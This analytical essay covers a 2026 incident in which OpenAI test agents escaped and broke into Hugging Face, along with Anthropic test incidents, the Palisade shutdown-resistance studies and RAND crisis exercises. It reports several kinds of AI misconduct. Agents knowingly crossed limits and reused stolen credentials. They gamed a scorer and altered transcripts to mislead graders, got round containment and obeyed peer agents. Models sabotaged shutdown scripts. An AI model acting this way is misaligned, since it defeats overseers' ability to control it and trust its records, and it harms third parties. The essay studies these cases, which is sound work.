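The two companies' accounts differ most on when the incident began. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July (quoted at length by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The dates are compatible because Hugging Face also counted what the agents did on an outside machine, which they used as a base before they got into its systems.

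Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) puts the beginning in May, when it says OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site. OpenAI's report confirms that agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, after finding them exposed on the internet. It says the 26 May activity belonged to unrelated research and that no evidence connects it with the July incident. Even if that is correct, the May activity was a useful warning, because an agent that could not find a file it needed had looked for it on Hugging Face with somebody else's credentials, two months before other agents did much the same on a far larger scale.

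Accounts of when Hugging Face noticed the intruder also differ. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it noticed the attack on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also said it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An automatic alert on Saturday that nobody saw until later would fit both accounts, but this is a guess.

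The remaining differences are small. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, lists the customer enquiry under 16 July instead of 17 July. Reuters reported that OpenAI found evidence of the escape in its logs over the weekend of 18–19 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. OpenAI says it linked the escape to Hugging Face only on 20 July. Investigators may well have learned that agents had escaped a day before they learned where they had gone.

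### What the truth would have changed

Not knowing the cause did little harm to Hugging Face's response but a lot to OpenAI's. If someone had told Hugging Face on 13 July that the intruder was an OpenAI test, it would still have needed to close the way in, rebuild its machines, replace its credentials and advise customers to replace theirs. If anything, it would have replaced more of its credentials, because the agents had been posting stolen ones where other agents could read them. Hugging Face would probably still have gone to the police, who would have had a company to question instead of an unknown hacker to find.

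Knowing the truth would have mattered most for actions only OpenAI could take. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them running. They kept working inside OpenAI's network for six more days, until the attack of 19 July. A message on 13 July might have prevented that attack. It would also have given an earlier warning to other people whose accounts the agents had used. OpenAI later counted four such accounts on four services.

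Hugging Face could also have asked for the transcripts. Without them, it reconstructed the intrusion from thousands of recorded actions, many of them encrypted, to work out things that OpenAI could look up. This took skill and provided a useful independent check on OpenAI's account, but it was a slow way to find out which systems needed attention. After the disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue but asked OpenAI to release the complete traces of the models' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

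OpenAI's own decisions would have changed much earlier. If the on-call staff had concluded on 27 June that agents were knowingly getting round their limits, they would have had good reason to stop the run. After the server failed, they would also have had reason to keep the tests off until somebody could explain the agents' behaviour, instead of restarting once the known flaw was fixed.

They would also have had to stop more than one model. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the attack on 19 July came from agents running on a third model, which had found keys and code that earlier agents left on the package server. Shutting down only the research model would have left the keys and code there for any other agent that found them.

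Even after the cause was known, a complete shutdown took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that everything using the research model's family had stopped. On 29 July, staff identified and shut down one more version that was still in light use. A containment plan that involves stopping every copy of a model depends on somebody knowing where all the copies are.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is plausible, but it was made in hindsight. When a monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, the people who investigated decided to let the test continue.

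### Why commercial models refused to help the victim

Hugging Face wanted AI to help it read more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the work. The notice did not name the models. Forlini later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of Hugging Face's requests.

An investigator who uses an AI model to analyse an intrusion has to give it real attack commands and malicious code and ask what they do. Someone planning to reuse the attack would make the same request, and could also claim to be an investigator. The security site teiss reports that attackers in recent intrusions got help from AI models by presenting the work as defensive, which has made AI companies wary of relaxing their rules.

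AI companies therefore face a small version of the duty officer's problem. They have to choose one response to a request that could come from a defender or a disguised attacker, and they risk either a false alarm (refusing the defender) or a missed attack (helping the attacker). A strict rule of refusing such requests may well do less harm on average if attackers ask often enough, but it does the most harm in an emergency, when defenders have the least time to argue.

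The obvious improvement is for AI providers to verify security teams before an emergency. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the intrusion. Admission a week earlier would have been more useful, although it would have created a different problem, because Hugging Face might then have asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part.

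Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. It estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the use of a Chinese model was attracting even more attention than the attack.

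Some of the reaction was about national rivalry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that if an American victim had assumed that American models were enough, attackers everywhere would have learned that such companies were not using the best defences available. Platformer reported that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools, partly out of frustration at the refusals.

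Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to check a capable model of their own and have it ready to run before an incident. That advice seems right regardless of which country the model comes from or who turns out to be responsible for the incident.

### Would a Chinese model have caused an international crisis?

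In his 3 August post, Schneier asked readers to imagine the same incident with "a Chinese model from a Chinese company" and wrote that it would be an international crisis. He gave no further argument, but one can test the idea against what the two companies knew on each date.

For the first week, nothing would have been different, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved. By the time it found out, the intrusion was over, so American officials would have had more time to decide how to react than they would have had during an attack.

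Much would also depend on what the investigators had found. Evidence that the agents ran on a Chinese model would barely help identify who had sent them, because anybody can download several of the best Chinese models, and Hugging Face was running one itself that week. The name of a server at a Chinese company would be better evidence, but an intruder might have broken into that server too. In the real case, investigators became confident only after both companies had compared records.

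Schneier's hypothetical is most convincing in that comparison. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face because it had found the credentials and wanted them replaced, and within a day it had publicly accepted responsibility. A Chinese company in its position would have had to tell an American company, unprompted, that it held stolen American credentials, knowing that the FBI might find out. It might have kept quiet, or its government might have told it to.

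If it had come forward, fewer people would have believed it. A government covering up spying would also say "Our test got out of control". Unlike CrowdStrike's account of its faulty update, the explanation for the Hugging Face intrusion depended on transcripts that only OpenAI held, and outside researchers could assess the agents' behaviour because OpenAI worked with them. A laboratory in Beijing might not cooperate with American investigators in the same way, so the true explanation could remain unproven for months while officials in Washington planned for the possibility of spying.

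Still, "crisis" is probably too strong a word for an incident that did so little harm. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. The United States has accused China of much worse. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with stealing the personal data of about 145 million people from the credit agency Equifax, and relations between the two countries, though already poor, did not break down. A serious diplomatic dispute seems more likely, perhaps with sanctions on the company.

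The prediction becomes more plausible at a tense moment like that of Solar Sunrise. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents got into a military supplier's network during a test, and this happened amid a confrontation at sea, the intrusion would look like preparation for war. The real incident has also made the innocent explanation more credible, because people now know that such accidents happen. That explanation would be as useful to a spy as to a Chinese company telling the truth.

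The hypothetical also works in reverse. The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the answers to their test, and they would have had the same reason to enter a Chinese platform that hosted the answers. Chinese investigators would then have found the name of an OpenAI server in their logs at least three days before OpenAI understood why it was there. ChinaTalk noted that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their August findings in Chinese as well as English. The translation lets officials in Beijing read the American explanation, but they would still have to take OpenAI's word for what its staff knew.

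## Working out what an AI system was trying to do

By 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face knew whose agents had carried out the intrusion. They did not yet know whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of their test, which would make the incident a malfunction, or had gone in knowing that it was off limits, which would make it adversarial AI behaviour.

Asking the agents what they were trying to do would prove little, because an agent that had cheated could also lie about it. Investigators have to rely on records of what the agents did and what they wrote to one another, and on the reasoning that current models write out before they act.

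The Hugging Face case is the best test so far of what such records can establish. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

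### Whether the agents knew

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

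A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though the board's users were already well into a hacking campaign. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that did.

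This is strong evidence that many agents knew they were breaking a limit, but METR did not establish how many. The search for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. An agent that joined without comment may also have known, or may never have considered whether it was breaking a limit.

Some agents also seem to have thought they had permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no power to authorise anything. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings. A researcher suggested to METR that this could explain why the agents followed one another's orders,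 but METR did not have the remit to check.

The victim could not have learned any of this from its own records. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, but the agents' reasoning, which became public four weeks later, contradicts this. The article also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That still looks right, since METR found little interest in destruction among the agents.

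### What they wanted from Hugging Face

In a reconstruction published on 27 July and quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. The five customer datasets the agents had opened were consistent with this explanation.

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. It says looking up solutions online was a main cause. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

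According to METR, however, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not mainly after the answers, because the board already contained a method for getting them. Each task in the test asks an agent to exploit a particular bug in a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Within four hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything, according to Redwood Research's summary of the joint investigation. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore needed to make it look as if they had exploited the bug, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

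To measure these motives, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels by hand. Most agents showed both interests, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. A record of another agent's attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

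Hugging Face's inference was more incomplete than wrong. An agent looking for the answers would have opened the same five datasets as one looking for the scorer's weaknesses, so investigators could tell the two apart only by reading the agent's written reasoning.

OpenAI's account also supports METR's version. Later in the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it. The check they expected did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

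Knowing which of the two motives the agents have helps a responder predict what they will do next. An agent that wants the answers has no reason to continue once it has them, but one that wants to fool the scorer may go on to attack the grading system, the logs and the machines they run on. The board's agents spent much of their time on these attacks. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some went back to attacking OpenAI's package server. A defender who thought they only wanted the answers might have expected them to stop.

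In the test, some agents with little time left, or with a record they thought the scorer would reject, volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. When one agent was reluctant to do so, another pressed it, arguing that the information would "save hundreds". This behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was trying to raise its own score. OpenAI likewise says that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group.

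Part of the cause was mundane. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up.

### Altered transcripts

METR found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of them, so that those parts do not match what happened. In their reasoning, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. Many agents also wanted to rewrite earlier parts of their records, but METR found none that had managed it by 13 July.

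The other 93% are not necessarily accurate. The search missed at least one alteration that the investigators found by other means, and it is most likely to miss skilful ones. METR thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely, because it would expect to see some attempts of middling quality between crude tests and perfect concealment. That argument is sensible, but it can't establish that any particular transcript is unaltered.

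The alterations cast doubt on the record of commands and their results, but the agents do not seem to have tried to falsify their written reasoning. One of them speculated that its thoughts might not be logged. In this case, the reasoning may therefore be better evidence of what the agents intended than the action log is of what they did. In most criminal investigations the reverse is true, because physical traces are harder to fake than a suspect's own account. The reasoning may not remain the better evidence, since a future model that has learned from the published reports could expect investigators to read it.

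An investigator can also consider which way an agent would have wanted to falsify the record. These agents were trying to look as if they had solved their tasks honestly, so an entry that shows an agent behaving properly deserves more suspicion than one that shows it cheating. But this reasoning doesn't help if somebody else wrote the entry. Anyone with access to the message board could post under any name, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. An investigator can sometimes use the transcripts to trace a message back to the action that produced it. METR tried this with 100 random messages to estimate how complete its set of transcripts was, and found the action behind 93 of them.

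The safest check is against a record on a machine that the agent did not control. Hugging Face, for example, compared the actions it had recovered with its own platform's logs. To falsify both, an agent would have had to tamper with two companies' systems in matching ways.

OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about the tampering. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two accounts would be consistent if OpenAI keeps a second log that the agents could not reach, or if it is referring only to attempts to erase earlier records. Neither organization explains the discrepancy. Anyone who depends on a developer's records in an emergency should ask early which logs the agent could have changed.

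### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators' conclusions changed a lot between visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more before the first visit ended. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. They later learned that these roughly 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set for the third visit.

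An earlier search for deception had missed the altered transcripts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records only on its second-to-last day. Cotra had also initially assumed that the agents wanted the answers. A report published after the first visit would probably have been right that agents knew the attack was out of bounds, but it would have treated the transcripts as more reliable than they were.

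Nobody could have read all the evidence in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. Most of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. METR did not catch the model lying but says it can't rule this out.

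OpenAI imposed other limits. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only this shorter period. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not test how it behaved under different instructions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

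METR also admits that it considered its relationship with AI companies while editing, because it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, and its openness about this concern is reassuring, but the arrangement gives a developer some influence over how an investigator describes the developer's model.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for containing "essentially no verbatim model reasoning" and for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The first criticism is fair to the technical report, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some short extracts. Without verbatim reasoning, readers have to rely on the company's description of the agents' motives. METR's extracts are few and selected, but readers can at least see why the investigators concluded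 that the agents knew.

METR published on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended. The investigators had an answer much sooner to the narrower question of whether some agents knew they were out of bounds, because they looked for it in a small sample during their first visit, which lasted about two days. Establishing how widespread that knowledge was, or what an agent ultimately wanted, is a much larger job. The water utility's duty officer could hope for help with the narrow question on the first day, if the vendor answers the phone and can find the right transcripts.

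### Models that thought they were in a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. By the time it published, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

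The models were trying to capture a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. While looking for fictional systems, the models found real ones and at first thought these were part of the exercise.

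Each of the three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in all four it continued. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
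- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. This is convincing for most of what happened, because security exercises normally contain realistic targets and the models had good reason to believe their instructions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that when the model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's detailed account mentions this rationalisation in only two of the four runs. It is unclear what the model thought in the other two, and it may have known that it was attacking an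 outsider. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR when it published.

Mythos 5 is harder to judge. It registered the limit and then adopted a belief under which the limit didn't apply. A person who did this might be honestly mistaken or looking for an excuse, and the written reasoning could look much the same either way. Anthropic says that going to such lengths was less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

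### When people mislead the model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had deliberately misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people intervened at only a few important decisions in each operation. The operators had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Anthropic published little of the evidence for its attribution, so outsiders have had to rely largely on its judgement.

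In both this campaign and the test incidents, a Claude model attacked real organisations while believing, at least for a time, that the work was legitimate. The spies planted that belief deliberately in the campaign, while Anthropic created it by mistake in the tests. An investigator who read only the model's reasoning could easily confuse the two cases, because the model may reason the same way whether it was misled deliberately or by accident. To distinguish misuse from malfunction, the investigator would have to find out who wrote the instructions, what else that account had done and who received the stolen data.

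Reading an AI's reasoning can help to show whether the AI knowingly broke a limit. If it did not, the investigator still has to find out whether a person meant the AI to do harm.

### What a victim could have noticed

Suppose three organisations each find an AI-driven intruder. OpenAI's agents are in one network, Anthropic's test models in another and the spies' agents in a third. None of the victims has its intruder's transcript.

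Neither speed nor technique would distinguish the three intruders, because all of them could work faster than people and use ordinary hacking techniques. The security-research software that Hugging Face noticed would not tell them apart either, because an AI company might use it in a test and a criminal might use it in an attack.

The data an intruder took is more useful evidence. Few human attackers would break into Hugging Face and open only datasets about hacking tests. Suppose a responder initially sees a 2% chance of a runaway test and a 98% chance of a human attacker. Suppose also that the AI agents in 80% of runaway tests would open only such datasets, but only 1% of human attackers would. By Bayes' rule, this evidence raises the probability of a runaway test to 62%. These figures are invented, and Hugging Face's real evidence was less clear because the agents also took credentials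 and source code. A responder may also have to wait until the intrusion is over to know what the intruder left alone.

Hugging Face had better evidence still, because while it was shutting the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from the outside machine they were using as a base. These included submissions to a test, which a human spy would have little reason to make. But the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, says that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face could recover after working out the encryption. Hugging Face may therefore have had the clues to the intruder's purpose several days before anyone could read them.

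If the victims of Anthropic's tests had noticed the intrusion, they might have wondered why someone was looking for a flag that their company had never had, or for the staff and systems of a fictional business. The victims of the espionage campaign might have noticed that the activity paused while the operators approved the next step, and that the intruders sought information a foreign government would want. The number of targets was also a clue, but only Anthropic or someone comparing many victims' reports could see it.

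A well-informed victim might therefore have distinguished the espionage from a runaway test. But it could not have distinguished OpenAI's agents, many of which knew they were breaking the rules, from a Claude model that mistook the victim for a simulation. Both send the same commands to the same server, and the developer has the record of the reasoning that separates them. A careful spy could also fake the signs of a runaway test, for example by stealing some benchmark data along with the data it wanted.

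### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Investigators who can still run the model can also study its intentions by changing its instructions and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A dispute in 2025 shows that this method is useful but leaves much unresolved.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would make their computer shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The result drew a lot of attention as possible evidence that an AI wanted to preserve itself.

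Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had a simpler explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and nobody had told them which instruction mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the experiment with instructions that explicitly gave the shutdown priority, the resistance disappeared.

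Palisade replied with a larger study that tested more models and many versions of the instructions, and it also found that wording made a large difference. But some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere, at rates of up to 97% under some versions. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain if the models simply didn't know which instruction took priority.

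Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that the first results could be explained without a wish to survive, and Palisade showed that ambiguity could not explain all the later ones. Palisade's results don't require a survival instinct either, because a model trying to finish its task has a reason to remove whatever would stop it.

If an AI system stops misbehaving when its instructions are made clearer, that is evidence that it had misunderstood them, and therefore that the incident was a malfunction. It isn't proof, because a system that had understood the original instructions might also stop if it took the clearer ones as a sign that it was being watched.

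OpenAI ran a similar experiment after the Hugging Face incident. In the same test, the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it had the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use. That system prompt may have made the model respect a limit it already knew about, rather than supplied clear instructions it had lacked. Many of the agents had written that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and METR reports that their instructions clearly allowed only one way of solving each task. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

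### Does a knowing breach without hostility count?

These cases suggest four questions for deciding whether an incident was adversarial AI behaviour. Had the system registered the limit before crossing it? Did it believe that someone with the authority to allow the act had done so? Did it continue after it had reason to know better? And did a person direct it to cause the harm?

| Case | Had it registered the limit? | Did it think it had permission? | Did it continue? | Did a person direct the harm? | Most likely cause |
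|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, in many transcripts | Some accepted other agents' approval | Nearly always | No | Adversarial AI behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the company was real | In at least two of four runs | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, then reasoned it away | Yes, because it thought the internet was simulated | Yes | No | Malfunction, with some doubt |
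| Anthropic's internal research model | Only late in the run | Until then | No, it stopped | No | Malfunction |
| The November 2025 campaign | The operators had disguised it | Apparently | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| o3 in Palisade's first test | Yes, but its instructions conflicted | Unclear | In most runs | No | Disputed |

The four questions don't cover whether the system was hostile to people, so by this test OpenAI's agents behaved adversarially even though their only goal was to pass an exam.

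There is a good case against calling these agents "adversarial", which suggests an enemy. They were not hostile to Hugging Face, they rarely tried to deceive people, and some of them refused tactics they considered unethical. They were doing what their training had sometimes rewarded, in a test with tasks that may have been impossible. A commenter on Cotra's post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the best description of a system that was simply trying very hard to complete its task. If that is right, the remedy is to fix the tasks and the training, as with any other defect. Treating the agents as an enemy could also frighten the public and encourage a government to respond to an engineering failure as if it were an attack.

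The case for using it is that the agents resisted people's attempts to control them. OpenAI shut off one route out of the test network, and agents found another within about a day. They shared stolen credentials, worked around security checks and tried to falsify the records used to evaluate them. Their goal was harmless, but that did not make them easier to contain. Cotra argues that they could have hidden their activity from people if that had been their aim, because the techniques they developed for fooling the scorer also affected records that humans read. Cotra describes the incident as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier. That is a personal judgement that METR's report does not make, and unlike the observation about the records, it depends on a forecast of what more capable agents would do next.

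On balance, the Hugging Face intrusion should count as adversarial AI behaviour. The category is mainly meant to help responders predict what a system will do, and a system that knowingly works around one limit will probably work around the next. That is why a quick reset, which Gruetzemacher recommends after an accident, failed when OpenAI rebuilt its package server.

Hostility still matters for other decisions. An agent that wants a better score may stop if its developer withdraws the test or tells it the task is impossible, but neither step would give an agent that wants to harm people a reason to stop. A government deciding whether it has been attacked also needs to know whether any person or AI meant it harm. An incident report should therefore state separately whether the system knew it was breaking a limit and what it was trying to achieve. A report on the July agents could answer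 the first question "yes, in many cases" with some confidence. It could answer the second "mainly to fool a scorer", with a note that an AI model assigned the motives and nobody checked its labels by hand.

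## Crisis exercises in which officials did not know who had attacked

OpenAI and Hugging Face could resolve the July intrusion between themselves, but if an AI-driven attack killed people, a government might have to decide whether to go to war. Most of the evidence on how senior officials would respond comes from crisis exercises, in which participants play cabinet members and discuss an invented emergency.

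### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The exercise closest to the duty officer's problem is Robot Insurgency, which the American research organisation RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour run, the participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

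In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and have started taking over factories. Their motives are unknown.

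All four groups spent part of the first half debating who was behind the attack, because their response, especially toward China, depended on the answer. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare forces to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI had gone rogue, they wanted China's help quickly, to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

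Participants saw these responses as incompatible. A government can't easily rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation in a shared emergency. If the United States wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's actions and mobilised against it, it would alienate the partner it most needed. Cooperating with China after a Chinese attack could show the attacker how American defences worked.

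The conflict is less severe for smaller steps. Calling China to ask whether its own systems were under attack would commit the United States to very little, and participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for such emergencies. China might lie, and even real damage there would not clear its government, since Russia's NotPetya attack also hit Russian companies. But the call would keep cooperation possible while investigators worked.

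Participants also wanted a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and a separate way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. Tracing the agents to a Chinese laboratory would not show whether the attack was intentional, and a president who acted on that finding alone might prepare for war over an accident. Participants did not know what form such a capability should take, but many thought the government would need help from AI companies, which employ most of the specialists.

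Participants also said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This makes sense for defensive measures, because delay would do more harm if a second attack came, but it is a poor reason to retaliate, because the prospect of another attack doesn't make any particular suspect more likely to be guilty.

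After learning that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to attack them but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The agents did not communicate, so participants also had to guess the agents' goals.

### What participants would do whoever was responsible

Because attribution was so difficult, participants looked for cause-independent steps, which they called "no-regret" options. They identified these:

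- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise robots, drones and self-driving vehicles that might be dangerous

Officials could regret some of these "no-regret" actions. Isolating a data centre that runs hospital records could do serious harm, and would achieve nothing if the attacker had never been there. Stronger defences are useful against any attacker, but officials can build few of them in the first hour of a crisis.

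All four groups of participants questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or what side effects unplugging them would have. They wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest systems, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, although two groups also discussed how putting switches in so many networked products could threaten security and civil rights.

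### Lost control and foreign interference together

RAND's participants began with an attack and later learned that an AI was behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that ran in nearly the opposite order, held on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, vulnerabilities in infrastructure, and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign actors, including China.

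This mixture is a useful addition because both explanations could be true at once. Foreign spies might have sabotaged the laboratory's controls, so that misuse caused the loss of control. Or the laboratory might have lost control of the AI by itself and have an obvious motive to blame spies. An official who assumes that only one explanation can be true might stop investigating one as soon as evidence for the other arrives.

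The institute published no record of what participants decided, so its account doesn't show whether anyone made this mistake. It reports that teams struggled to verify intelligence, contain the incident and choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. RAND's participants also wanted a detailed response plan. The institute's staff have continued to work on the subject, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) covers the warning signs of loss of control.

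### Deciding on weak evidence

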